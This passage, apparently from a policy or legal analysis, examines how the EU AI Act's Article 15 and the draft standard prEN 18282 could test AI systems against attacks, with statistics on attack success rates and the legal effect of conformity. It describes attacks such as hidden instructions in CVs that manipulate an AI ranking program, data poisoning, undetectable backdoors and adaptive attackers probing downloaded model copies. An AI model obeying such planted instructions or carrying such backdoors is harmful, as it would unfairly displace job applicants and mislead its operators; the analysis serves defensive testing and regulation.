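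Before training, the ranking company would have to remove duplicates from the hiring records and then set some aside at random as non-members for its test. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used benchmark that instead took its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written from 2023 onwards. A simple classifier with no access to the language model identified 94.7 per cent of the members at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, just from differences in the text. When Wang and colleagues split the data fairly, six published attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters did no better than chance. A company that compared last year's applicants with this year's could make the same mistake as the benchmark.

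Cooper and colleagues' method can certify false-positive rates only in steps of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of non-member records set aside, so a test at 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 of them. An acceptance criterion could then require that an attacker who has the public model, and sees everything a customer sees, identifies no more than 0.5 per cent of members at that false-positive rate. The company would still have to justify the 0.5 per cent figure.

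### Testing for model flaws

Clause 10.5 covers measures against model flaws, but no testing clause has the same name. The closest match is clause 11.7, "Model or algorithm exploitation testing", which is at most a page long.

The reading proposed in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, may work as a legal catch-all, but it is too open-ended for a test. Nobody can show that a model has no exploitable flaw of any kind, and two assessors would look for different ones. For testing, the drafters could define a model flaw as a relation between inputs and outputs that meets three conditions:

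- nobody planted it, since a planted one would be poisoning;
- the system's intended purpose does not justify it;
- an outsider can exploit it through a cheap change that the system does not check.

To test the credit-scoring model that favours applicants who name a certain employer, the provider could collect 1,000 refused applications and replace the employer in each with 300 common employer names in turn, leaving everything else unchanged. It might decide beforehand that no name may turn more than 1 per cent of refusals into approvals, in which case the system would fail if one name produced 60 approvals. But if the bank checked every employer against a payslip, applicants could not get approved by naming a false employer, and the same model could pass as part of a more secure system.

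Other tests could check relations that should always hold. Adding a debt should not raise a credit score, and repeating a sentence in a CV should not improve its rank. A program could also look for flaws that nobody suspects by varying every unverified field and recording which values raise the score most.

A narrower definition makes the result repeatable, but it leaves some weaknesses untested. For example, two harmless-looking entries might raise a credit score only in combination, and a program that varies one field at a time would miss the effect. Article 15(5) still applies to such weaknesses, so the drafters would need to state which relations clause 11.7 covers and have red-team testers look for weaknesses outside them.

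## What a passed test shows

Each test of a system's resistance to attack produces a number, such as the share of hidden instructions that lifted a CV into the top 20, and someone has to decide whether that number is good enough. CEN-CENELEC's draft provides "objective criteria" for this decision, according to its scope statement. But its principles let providers justify using alternatives to techniques that are not feasible, and state that protection against all attacks is not guaranteed.

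Criteria can be objective without guaranteeing security. A crash test can give the same result whoever runs it, even though people still die in cars that passed. Allowing alternative techniques is harder to reconcile with objectivity, especially if the criteria apply to techniques rather than goals. Suppose the CV-ranking company cannot scan its downloaded model for backdoors and relies on human review instead. A criterion for scanners, such as finding nine in ten planted triggers, would have nothing to measure, and an assessor would have only the company's justification to assess. A criterion for the goal, such as a limit on how often a planted trigger changes who gets an interview, would work for human review too. The scope statement refers to a "vulnerability-related goal", which suggests that the drafters had goals in mind.

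### Who sets the pass mark

Clause 11.9 of CEN-CENELEC's draft is headed "Acceptance criteria". Its text is not public, but in the contents list of the German edition it starts on the same page as both the preceding clause, on red-team testing, and the opening parts of clause 12, so it fills only part of a page. No annex title mentions thresholds. The clause could hold a single figure, but hardly a separate pass mark for each attack and each kind of system. It more probably requires providers to set their own criteria.

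The standard could set the pass criterion, for example that no more than one in 1,000 hidden instructions may lift a CV into the top 20. Any assessor with the test results could then check whether the system met it. If the provider sets the criterion instead, an assessor can still check that the provider chose it before testing, as Article 9(8) requires, and that the results meet it. But whether the criterion is strict enough is a matter of judgement.

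A single pass mark for every kind of system would be too lenient for some and too strict for others, and providers would design their products to pass the published test. But a company that sets its own pass mark profits from a lenient one, and usually no outsider reviews the choice before the product goes on sale.

In the earlier example, one company tolerated two displaced applicants per vacancy and its competitor only one per hundred vacancies. If each vacancy receives 8 hidden instructions, and each instruction that works displaces one applicant, the first company can accept an attack success rate of up to 25 per cent and its competitor only 0.125 per cent.

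A standard could make such choices easier to compare without setting the figure. It could fix the level of statistical confidence and require providers to state how many attempts a real attacker would get and to report every round of testing, including the failed ones. Assessors could then recalculate the result, and would mainly have to judge the assumptions about the attacker and how much harm is tolerable.

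### The statistics of a clean test

Suppose the company tries 300 hidden instructions and none of them works. The true success rate may still be above zero, because a rare weakness can escape 300 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attack on a program has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 independent attempts will all fail about 4.9 per cent of the time. A program with a higher attack success rate would pass the test even less often. A pass therefore bounds the success rate at about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* attempts without a success give an upper bound of about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

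A rate of 1 per cent can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Someone with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The table shows how much testing it takes to bring that figure down:

| Attempts in the test, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds, if the rate is at the bound |
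|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The company that tolerates an attack success rate of 0.125 per cent needs about 2,400 attempts without a successful attack, while its lenient competitor needs 11. If one attack succeeds, a company needs 473 attempts instead of about 300 to show a rate below 1 per cent.

These figures are valid only if the attempts are independent, and test attacks often are not. If the 300 instructions are variations on 10 templates, and all versions of a template work or fail together, the company has in effect made only 10 attempts, and the bound rises to 26 per cent.

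Repeating the whole test can also mislead. If the true rate is exactly 1 per cent and the company runs ten rounds of 300 attempts without improving the program, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one round will have no successful attempts. Reporting only that round would make very weak evidence look strong.

### Attackers who search for the exception

The bound applies only to the kind of attack tested. It assumes that real attacks are drawn at random from the same pool as the test attacks, but an attacker who adapts does not choose attacks at random.

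Suppose one in 10,000 wordings of a hidden instruction gets past the program's defences. A test with 300 random wordings will miss the weakness 97 per cent of the time. But an applicant who has downloaded the same underlying model can try 50,000 wordings on his own copy, and has a 99 per cent chance of finding one that works on it. If that wording also works on the company's program, his success rate is close to 100 per cent.

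A larger random test would only measure average performance more precisely, but the attacker cares about the exceptions. This helps explain why adaptive attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined.

For such attackers, measuring effort makes more sense. The company could give two specialists the model's parameters and 200 hours, and record how long their first successful attack takes. The result does not translate into a probability, and a cleverer attacker might need only an afternoon. Still, the company can compare the result with the time and skill it expects real attackers to have. Even this kind of test will miss some weaknesses, including backdoors built so that no efficient test can detect them.

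### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that a system is robust only in the sense that some aspect of its performance ("robustness of what") stays stable under particular changes ("robustness to what"). The need to describe the attacker is part of this more general point.

Which errors matter most depends on the system's purpose. A filter that selects videos for children should above all let nothing harmful through, even if it blocks some harmless videos. A shop that uses AI to detect shoplifters may prefer some false alarms to missed thefts. An attack that doubles the number of false alarms would hardly matter in either case, but it would matter a great deal in a system that accuses people of benefit fraud.

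The changes that matter depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images:

| | Kidney cancer in tissue slides | Signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Change tested | Six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths | Different patients: training images from China, test images from China and the United States |
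| Measure | Ability to tell diseased from healthy before and after, plus the attacks' success rate | Ability to tell diseased from healthy before and after |

Both systems could be labelled "robust", but a buyer would not learn from the label that the tuberculosis study included no attacks, or which attacks the other system faced.

The comparison shows less about what standards need, because the researchers in each study chose their own question. An altered X-ray might fool the tuberculosis model just as easily. Article 15 would require the providers of both systems to consider accidents as well as attacks. The context affects who would want to attack, what access they would have and how much harm an error would do. It therefore matters more for choosing the attacker model and the pass mark than for deciding whether to test for attacks at all.

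Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. General standards would supply principles and common terms. Standards for each domain would list the changes its systems may face, with their causes and possible countermeasures. The European standards bodies would also run a shared repository that links methods, benchmarks and their limitations to particular risks. Providers could add proposed methods and reports of their experience, which would be for information only until an official update.

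Such a repository could help standards keep up with new attacks. The researchers wrote mainly about the planned robustness standards, half a year before prEN 18282 went out for comment. They doubted that general standards alone could satisfy the Commission's request.

### The case for one standard

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre takes nearly the opposite view. Tamponi and colleagues report that it wants a small number of *horizontal* requirements, which apply across sectors, and sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary. It also expects the horizontal requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to a specific use. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible, although they accept that horizontal standards are more efficient to develop and easier to maintain.

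The case for horizontal standards is stronger for attacks than for accidental faults. A programmer who hides instructions in a CV can use the same technique on a loan application or an asylum file, especially if all three systems use the same language model. Separate standards would have to describe the attack three times, and a correction to one might take years to reach the others. Time is also short. JTC 21 missed its deadlines with only one cybersecurity standard to write, and separate standards for the eight headings of Annex III would need many more experts.

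Much of the common material already exists. The attacks in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* are not tied to any industry. ETSI also has a baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, with a principle headed "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation". That heading illustrates the weakness of horizontal rules, because Article 15(5) already uses the word "appropriate" and a provider still has to work out what it means for a surgical robot.

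Attackers could read a shared repository, and providers would have little reason to report failures that embarrass them. The repository's editors might receive mostly success stories unless they accepted anonymous reports or an authority required providers to report failures.

It is probably best for a horizontal standard to prescribe test methods and for sector standards to set the limits that depend on the consequences of an attack. Designing an injection test, calculating a bound and describing an attacker's knowledge are much the same in every sector. But how many successful attacks are tolerable, and how many tries an attacker gets, depends on whether the system ranks job applicants or guides a surgical instrument. Sector standards could cover those two questions in a few pages each.

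### When a result expires

A test result applies to one version of a system, one set of attacks and one setting. The draft's clause on life cycle triggers will presumably specify when to test again.

The provider may change the system, and even changes smaller than retraining can matter as much as retraining does. The draft includes system prompts and the settings that connect the model to other software in a system's *configuration*, because they influence the model's behaviour. If the ranking company rewrites one sentence of its prompt, an injection that failed last week may work. A supplier that runs the language model on its own servers may also replace it with a newer version, so the company needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of such changes.

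New attacks can also make a test result obsolete, even if the system stays the same. The result still holds for the attacks that were tested, but the test no longer reflects what real attackers do.

New uses have a similar effect, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the company starts selling its program to hospitals that accept scanned certificates as well as CVs. Applicants can now hide instructions in images, so the attack surface is larger. A successful attack could also put an unqualified nurse on a ward, so the tolerable success rate for attacks is lower.

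Repeating the old test after each change takes little effort and catches defences that have stopped working. But the test gives weaker evidence of security over time, because developers fix the failures it reveals. After several rounds, the program may resist those 300 instructions and few others. The company therefore also needs to test with new attacks that its developers have not seen.

AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, already gives some of this advice in its guides for providers. In its robustness guide, AESIA (2025) tells providers to update their documentation with the results of new evaluations after a relevant change to the model, retraining or a change in the operating context. In its cybersecurity guide, AESIA (2025) uses the example of a system that awards public aid. One team develops the model and another attacks it, using automated attacks that run at every change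 and need updating whenever new vulnerabilities become known.

### Why tests of parts do not add up

The ranking company might test a filter for hidden text and a language model separately, and find that each stops 99 per cent of injections. If the two failed independently, one injection in 10,000 would get past both. But if the wordings that get past the filter also get past the model, one in 100 will get through. An adaptive attacker looks for wordings that work against both. The company cannot learn from separate tests which figure is right.

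Combining bounds for different attacks also weakens them. Suppose the company has tested four kinds of attack and bounded the success rate of each at 1 per cent. An attacker who tries each once could succeed up to 4 per cent of the time. Each bound also has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the company can be only 80 per cent confident that all four hold.

One attack can also help prepare another. For example, an attacker can extract a copy of the model and use it to plan an evasion attack. A company might accept a small leak of information in its confidentiality test and a small error rate in its evasion test, and not notice that the leak makes the errors much easier to cause.

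Other weaknesses arise only when the parts are combined. The Spanish cybersecurity guide distinguishes model defects, caused by the model's design, data or training, from integration defects, such as a wrong setting or an insecure software library. In the aid example, regional and local authorities install the system on their own machines, where the hardware and library versions may differ from those the provider tested. The provider therefore packages the software so that every authority runs it in the same environment.

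A test of the complete system, with the settings that customers use, is the only direct evidence of how the parts work together. However, a pass does not show which part stopped the attacks. If the filter stopped them all, the test does not show how the model would behave if an attack got past it. The company needs component tests to find out.

### The Spanish guides as interim practice

Until prEN 18282 is finished, the Spanish guides are among the most detailed official advice on Article 15. They are part of a set of 16 that came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of the Act's requirements, according to ECIJA's *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI Regulation*. AESIA describes them as non-binding recommendations until the harmonised standards are ready. The versions of 10 December 2025 predate the Digital Omnibus, and AESIA planned to update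 them once the Omnibus passed.

The cybersecurity guide starts with lists of the system's assets and of everyone who works with them. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities, chooses controls and reviews them periodically. Long tables match vulnerabilities with controls. For training data that may contain poisoned samples, for instance, AESIA suggests using statistical methods to find outliers, but warns providers to investigate an unusual record before deleting it. The guide also covers threats that Article 15(5) does not name, such as queries designed to exhaust a system's computing power and attempts to infer secrets from its electricity consumption.

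In another example, cameras record employees' attendance, and an employee might wear a T-shirt with a pattern that makes the system miss him or mistake him for a colleague. The provider scans for vulnerabilities at every release and whenever it adds training data, reviews its security every quarter, and has an outside auditor check it once a year.

These are useful working habits, but the tables rarely show how well a control works. The defences against evasion include *defensive distillation*, which trains a model on the graded outputs of another model to make it less sensitive to small changes. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated this defence with an attack now named after them, which is also in ETSI's catalogue. A provider could put the control in place, mark the vulnerability as addressed and remain exposed to a well-known attack. The guide also recommends attacking the model with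 specialised tools, which would reveal the problem if the provider chose the right attack.

The robustness guide is more explicit about measurement. The provider sets requirements and metrics, plans and runs experiments, analyses the results and decides whether the system is robust enough. AESIA leaves the minimum values to the provider, who must document them. It also points out that tests around particular samples give only a *local* guarantee, which does not extend to other samples.

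In one example, the provider of a system that detects false police reports takes equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5 per cent of the words at random and checks whether the classification changes. This is a sensible test for accidental variation, the guide's subject. But a person who wants the police to believe a false report would choose the words deliberately, so the result could not support a claim under Article 15(5).

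If a system is not robust enough, AESIA advises the provider to return to an earlier stage and repeat the cycle until it reaches its goal. The provider may add objectives or metrics, redesign the experiments or correct the analysis. Developers need that freedom while improving a system, but in a final test it would let a provider keep changing the experiment until the system passed. A provider who follows the guide should therefore fix the metrics, the attacks and the pass mark before the last round, and run that round on data not used in earlier rounds.

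## What the presumption of conformity does in law

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to all or part of a cited harmonised standard (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This reduces providers' uncertainty about whether an authority will accept even thorough test results as proof of compliance. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

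### When the presumption begins and ends

A standard gets its legal force from the publication of its reference in the Official Journal, as the General Court held in *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017). A provider who follows prEN 18282 after it is published but before it is cited in the Official Journal therefore has useful evidence of conformity but no presumption of it.

The case itself was about how a presumption ends. Inspectors for Latvia's consumer authority measured 87 mm between the blade of an electric lawn mower and the rear wall of its housing. The 2010 version of the harmonised standard required at least 120 mm. The manufacturer had followed the 2006 version, which set no minimum distance. The Commission backed Latvia's measures solely because the mower did not meet the 2010 version.

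The General Court found that this was an error of law. The Commission had cited the new version in April 2011 without setting an end date for the old one, so the date chosen by the standards body applied. The old version therefore gave a presumption of conformity until 31 August 2013, and manufacturers could rely on either version for almost two years and five months.

The same could happen with prEN 18282, since JTC 21 is to start on a second version as soon as it publishes the first. Suppose the second version adds a test against attackers who have downloaded the underlying model. Providers who follow the first version would keep their presumption until its withdrawal date, unless the Commission sets an earlier one. A two-year overlap suits lawn mowers, but attackers could use that time to exploit the weakness the new test was meant to find.

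### How Annex ZA marks the extent

A harmonised standard need not cover every relevant requirement, but Annex ZA, its table of clauses and legal requirements, must match the real coverage and should refer to specific clauses, not whole sections, as Mlanao (2025) explains in *Annex Z*, a CEN-CENELEC training course. Part of the table in prEN 18282 might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Requirement in Article 15(5) | Clauses | Remarks |
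|---|---|---|
| Measures against data poisoning | 10.1, 11.4 | Covered |
| Measures against model flaws | 10.5, 11.7 | Covered for flaws that the specified tests can find |
| Resilience against attempts to exploit system vulnerabilities | 6 to 11 | AI-specific vulnerabilities only |

With this table, the CV-ranking company could claim the presumption for its checks on hiring records. It would need other evidence that the database holding those records is secure.

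Some clauses may not appear in the Annex ZA table. According to CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU*, a standard's scope can be broader than its link to EU law, and the presumption does not extend to the additional material. Mlanao notes that the consultants who check drafts against the legislation can only make recommendations about such clauses. Drafters could therefore avoid an objection to a weak clause by leaving it out of the table, although providers would then gain no presumption from it.

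The presumption depends on what the standard "actually" covers, according to the European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016). The table in Annex ZA does not create the presumption, because the annex is only informative. Suppose the table listed data poisoning as covered, but clause 10.1 required only a written policy on it. An authority could argue that the standard did not cover the requirement and that no presumption arose. The provider could reply that the Commission had checked the table before citing the standard, and that companies must be able to rely on the Official Journal.

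It is not certain who would win. The General Court relied on legal certainty in the lawn mower case, but that dispute was about dates, not content. The Commission describes citation as an endorsement based on "sufficient (but not absolute) certainty" that a standard satisfies the law. KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety in standards, advises users in its note *Presumption of conformity* to carry out their own risk assessment, because citation does not guarantee that a standard covers everything necessary.

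A provider who applies only part of a standard can claim the presumption for the requirements that part covers. How useful this is depends on how the table links clauses to requirements. With the invented entries above, a provider could follow clauses 10.1 and 11.4, claim the presumption for data poisoning, and justify its compliance with the other requirements itself. If the table instead linked data poisoning to the whole procedure in clauses 5 to 12, a provider who skipped the threat analysis would lose the presumption for data poisoning too.

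### What an authority has to show

A provider normally has to convince the authority that its system meets Article 15(5). The presumption shifts this burden of proof to the authority, which then has to show that the system falls short despite the standard. The Act does not spell out this shift, but it follows from the word "presumed". Rödl & Partner's *Harmonised standards* describes the same shift for cosmetics. A British regulation of 2016 based on the same system, headed *Presumption of conformity*, states that the presumption "is rebuttable".

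An authority can challenge the presumption by showing that the provider did not follow the standard. For example, the ranking company might have documented a test that it never ran. To find such evidence, authorities can use Article 74, which gives them access to the provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can also get the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient.

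If the provider did follow the standard, the authority has to show that the system still fails the legal requirement. This is harder, because Article 15(5) requires the system to be resilient to attacks but doesn't require it to withstand every one. Suppose the authority hides instructions in 1,000 CVs and 40 of them reach the top 20. It would have to argue that a success rate of 4 per cent is too high for a system that affects people's jobs. The provider might reply that it followed the standard in setting a limit of 5 per cent before testing.

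Under Article 79 of the Act, an authority that restricts a system must tell the Commission and the other member states whether "shortcomings in the harmonised standards" contributed to the non-compliance. If the Commission agrees that the standard is at fault, Article 81 requires it to start the formal objection procedure against the standard. One provider's failure could therefore end the presumption of conformity for everyone who uses the same clause.

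People and bodies outside the authority can also prompt an investigation. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain under Article 85, including an applicant who thinks others are manipulating the ranking. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the authority to organise technical tests if the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed.

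### Who assesses the system before sale

For some systems, harmonised standards also affect who carries out the conformity assessment. Article 43 distinguishes these cases:

| System | Who assesses it | Effect of applying harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body | The provider may choose internal control only if it applies the standards in full |
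| The other seven headings of Annex III | The provider | None on the procedure |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | If that law lets manufacturers who apply standards assess themselves, they must also apply standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems |

A company that sells face recognition to shopping centres for a lawful use listed in Annex III may choose between assessing the system itself and hiring a notified body if it applies the harmonised standards. It must use a notified body if it applies a standard only in part, or if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, a notified body has to assess the restricted part.

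This company needs to follow the other standards as well as prEN 18282, because the assessment covers all the requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to human oversight. If the late standard on robustness is still missing in December 2027, the company will probably need a notified body even if it follows prEN 18282 fully.

It is less clear what happens if a cited standard leaves a gap, as prEN 18282 does for conventional IT security. For biometric systems, the test in Article 43 is whether the provider applied the harmonised standards, not whether they cover everything. The rule for manufacturers under Annex I is stricter, because their standards must cover "all requirements". A manufacturer could therefore lose the right to assess its own product because of a gap in Annex ZA.

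If a biometric system, such as the border cameras, is for immigration, asylum or law enforcement authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For border management this will usually be the national data protection authority, which may have more experience with unlawful databases than with attacks on face recognition, such as printed glasses.

The CV-ranking company assesses its own program, without outside review, whether or not it follows a standard. Following prEN 18282 only makes it easier for the company to show that it complies. The Commission may extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III categories if self-assessment proves ineffective, taking into account whether enough qualified assessors are available.

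The notified body that assesses a surgical robot under medical device law also checks it against Article 15, if the body meets certain conditions on competence and independence. Such bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The same law requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws protect people well enough to limit Article 15 and other requirements, and to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product law together.

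Another new rule applies when the same company develops a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it. If the system needs outside assessment and the Commission's AI Office supervises it, the Office is responsible for the assessment, but notified bodies carry it out on the Commission's behalf.

A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for systems under Annex III and five for products under Annex I. The body must reassess the system before extending the certificate. Article 43 sets no comparable expiry date for a provider's own assessment, so a biometric provider who uses the standards to avoid a notified body also avoids this periodic outside check.

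### When the presumption gives no protection

Under Article 82, an authority can act against a system without rebutting the presumption, because the article covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. After evaluating the system and consulting the national body responsible for the relevant rights, the authority must require the provider, or another company involved, to remove the risk.

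Suppose someone publishes a glasses pattern that defeats the border cameras, and no generally acknowledged defence exists. The provider may have followed every clause of the standard, and the authority may have no case under Article 15(5). The authority could still require the provider to have a guard check every traveller who wears patterned glasses. It must inform the Commission and the other member states of the measure, and the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

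Article 82 makes the presumption much less dangerous to the public, because an authority can act without waiting for a better standard. But someone has to notice the risk first, and job applicants who lose an interview because of another person's hidden instruction usually never learn why.

Providers must also report serious incidents, whether or not they followed a standard. They generally have 15 days, but only 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This matters after an attack because a company may want to retrain the model immediately, which would destroy the evidence of a backdoor. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

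A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. It is either a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan in the original assessment, or a change to the system's intended purpose. There is an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, which covers changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. If such a system learns from poisoned data to favour one agency's candidates, the exception is unlikely to apply, because the provider did not plan that change.

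Many changes that weaken a system's defences may not count as substantial modifications. The ranking company might consider a one-sentence edit to its system prompt too minor for a new assessment, even if the edit lets injections through. But if the edited program no longer conforms to the standard, the company loses the basis for the presumption even without a formal reassessment.

### Claims for damages

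The presumption in Article 40 concerns the requirements of the AI Act. It does not prevent someone who has been harmed from suing the provider, or require a court to find that the product was safe.

The closest ruling by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, is *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)* (2016), known as *James Elliott*. An Irish builder sued a supplier of crushed stone covered by a harmonised standard after cracks appeared in a building. EU law presumed that construction products meeting the standard were fit for use. The Court held that this presumption served the free movement of goods and did not bind a national court deciding whether the stone was of good enough quality under sales contract law.

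The AI Act's presumption has a similar purpose, so the same reasoning probably applies when a hospital sues the provider of a triage program that an attacker manipulated. The provider could still use its compliance as evidence that it took reasonable care, and a court might give that evidence considerable weight.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, contains no presumption that a product is free of defects if it meets a harmonised standard. Courts consider safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity, when they decide whether a product is defective. They presume a defect if a claimant shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the damage. A manufacturer is exempt from liability if the defect results from compliance with legal requirements, but this defence is unlikely to cover compliance with a voluntary standard.

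Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A patient injured by a surgical robot could claim under it, but an applicant who lost an interview to someone who cheated would need another legal basis, such as national law.

### Other routes to compliance

Providers can show that they meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 in several ways:

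| Route | Legal effect | Can it give a biometric provider the choice of internal control? |
|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standard | Presumption for the requirements it covers | Yes, if applied in full |
| Common specifications | Presumption for the requirements they cover | Yes |
| Certificate under the EU Cybersecurity Act | Presumption for the cybersecurity requirements it covers | Article 43 does not provide for this |
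| Cyber Resilience Act | System deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements, under three conditions | Article 43 does not provide for this |
| The provider's own justification | No presumption | No |

Common specifications, the Commission's substitute for missing standards, have almost the same effect as harmonised standards. The next two routes cover only cybersecurity, so a provider who uses one of them still has to meet all the other requirements, including those on accuracy and accidental faults.

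The *Cybersecurity Act* of 2019 allows the EU to set up certification schemes for digital products and services. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate or statement of conformity from such a scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference, but only as far as the certificate or statement covers those requirements. A certificate for the chip that encrypts the border cameras' pictures, for example, would not show that the cameras resist evasion. Certification will help show resistance to attacks on AI only if a scheme includes such attacks in its evaluation.

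The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, but not medical devices, so the maker of a surgical robot cannot use it. A provider that offers its program only as an online service may also fall outside the Act.

The rule linking the two laws is in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Digital Omnibus added a matching paragraph to Article 42 of the AI Act. The addition was meant to make the link easier to find without changing it, as a recital in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The text on EUR-Lex sets three conditions for a product to count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements:

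1. The product fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements for products.
2. The manufacturer's processes fulfil its requirements for handling vulnerabilities.
3. The EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's formal statement that the product complies, demonstrates that the product achieves the level of protection required by Article 15.

### Could a product skip the tests for poisoning and evasion?

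Article 12 does not mention tests for poisoning or evasion. A manufacturer might work towards the first two conditions with secure default settings, prompt security updates and a contact point for reporting vulnerabilities, but these measures would not stop someone from fooling a face recognition system by wearing printed glasses.

The third condition is the main safeguard, because a declaration can hardly demonstrate the level of protection required by Article 15 if the manufacturer has ignored the attacks listed in Article 15(5). Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act says that the manufacturer's risk assessment should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Both that recital and Recital 77 of the AI Act limit the effect to the requirements that the declaration covers.

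However, neither recital requires a particular test, and the manufacturer writes the declaration. Article 12 normally applies the AI Act's own assessment procedure, so the CV-ranking company would assess itself under this route too. It could sign a declaration after analysing poisoning only on paper, and no outsider would have to check it before the program went on sale. A declaration that did not demonstrate the required protection would give the company no legal benefit, but it could still sell the program until an authority investigated.

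The Cyber Resilience Act sets stricter assessment procedures for some products that it classes as important or critical, for instance because they authenticate users or detect intruders. Even where the AI Act would allow internal control, these procedures can replace it for the cybersecurity requirements, so a provider cannot always avoid the outside assessment that the Cyber Resilience Act requires.

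Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, but the duties on risk management and testing in Article 9 still apply. A company that skipped all tests for poisoning would struggle to show that it had managed that risk. Authorities can also act under Article 82 against a system that complies but remains dangerous.

Article 12 uses "deemed", which sounds more final than "presumed", so a provider might argue that authorities cannot question its declaration. The third condition makes that argument weak, because an authority must be able to check whether the declaration demonstrates what the law requires. An explicit duty to report the results of tests against the listed attacks would remove the doubt.

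### Two published standards on security

The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets out generic principles for managing cybersecurity from design to the end of a product's life, and more detailed standards for particular products will build on it. More than 30 standards are in preparation. The announcement does not mention a citation in the Official Journal.

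Even after it is cited under the Cyber Resilience Act, this standard could help only indirectly with Article 15. A manufacturer would use it to support the first two conditions of that Act's Article 12 and would still have to meet the third. It may be more useful alongside prEN 18282, because it covers general product security, which prEN 18282 leaves out, and includes cloud services that support a product.

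ETSI EN 304 223, unlike prEN 18282, is finished. It contains 13 principles for securing AI, arranged in five phases from design to end of life, and covers data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. However, a European standard is not automatically a harmonised one. The Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have cited EN 304 223 under the Act, so following the standard would give no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

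EN 304 223 also has a narrower scope than the Act. It covers systems based on deep neural networks, including generative AI, whereas Article 15 also applies to a credit-scoring program that uses a simple statistical model.

A provider can still use EN 304 223 as part of its own justification. The ranking company could follow it now, keep records of its tests, and explain how each measure meets Article 15(5). An authority would have to consider that evidence on its merits, but the company would bear the burden of showing that it was enough. If the Commission later cites prEN 18282, the company could compare its existing work with the clauses in Annex ZA and add whatever was missing.

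## How much a presumption could justifiably cover

The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authority. This is reasonable if nearly all systems that meet the standard are secure enough.

Suppose 80 of 100 CV-ranking programs resist hidden instructions well enough to comply with Article 15(5) and 20 do not. If 95 per cent of the compliant programs and 60 per cent of the non-compliant ones pass a test, 76 compliant and 12 non-compliant programs pass. About 86 per cent of the programs that pass then comply, only slightly more than the 80 per cent an authority could have assumed without a test. If a harder test let through as many compliant programs but only 10 per cent of the non-compliant ones, the figure would be 97 per cent.

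Nobody can measure these rates for prEN 18282 until providers use it, but the Commission has to decide before then how much the presumption should cover. It has several options, some of which it could combine.

### Credit for following the procedure

The most generous option is to give the presumption to any provider that follows the standard's procedure. The principles of prEN 18282 come closest to this, since they let providers justify alternative measures and don't guarantee protection against all attacks. The best argument for this option is that Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of security, which differs between a surgical robot and a CV sorter, so a standard can explain how to find that level but can't set a single one for every system.

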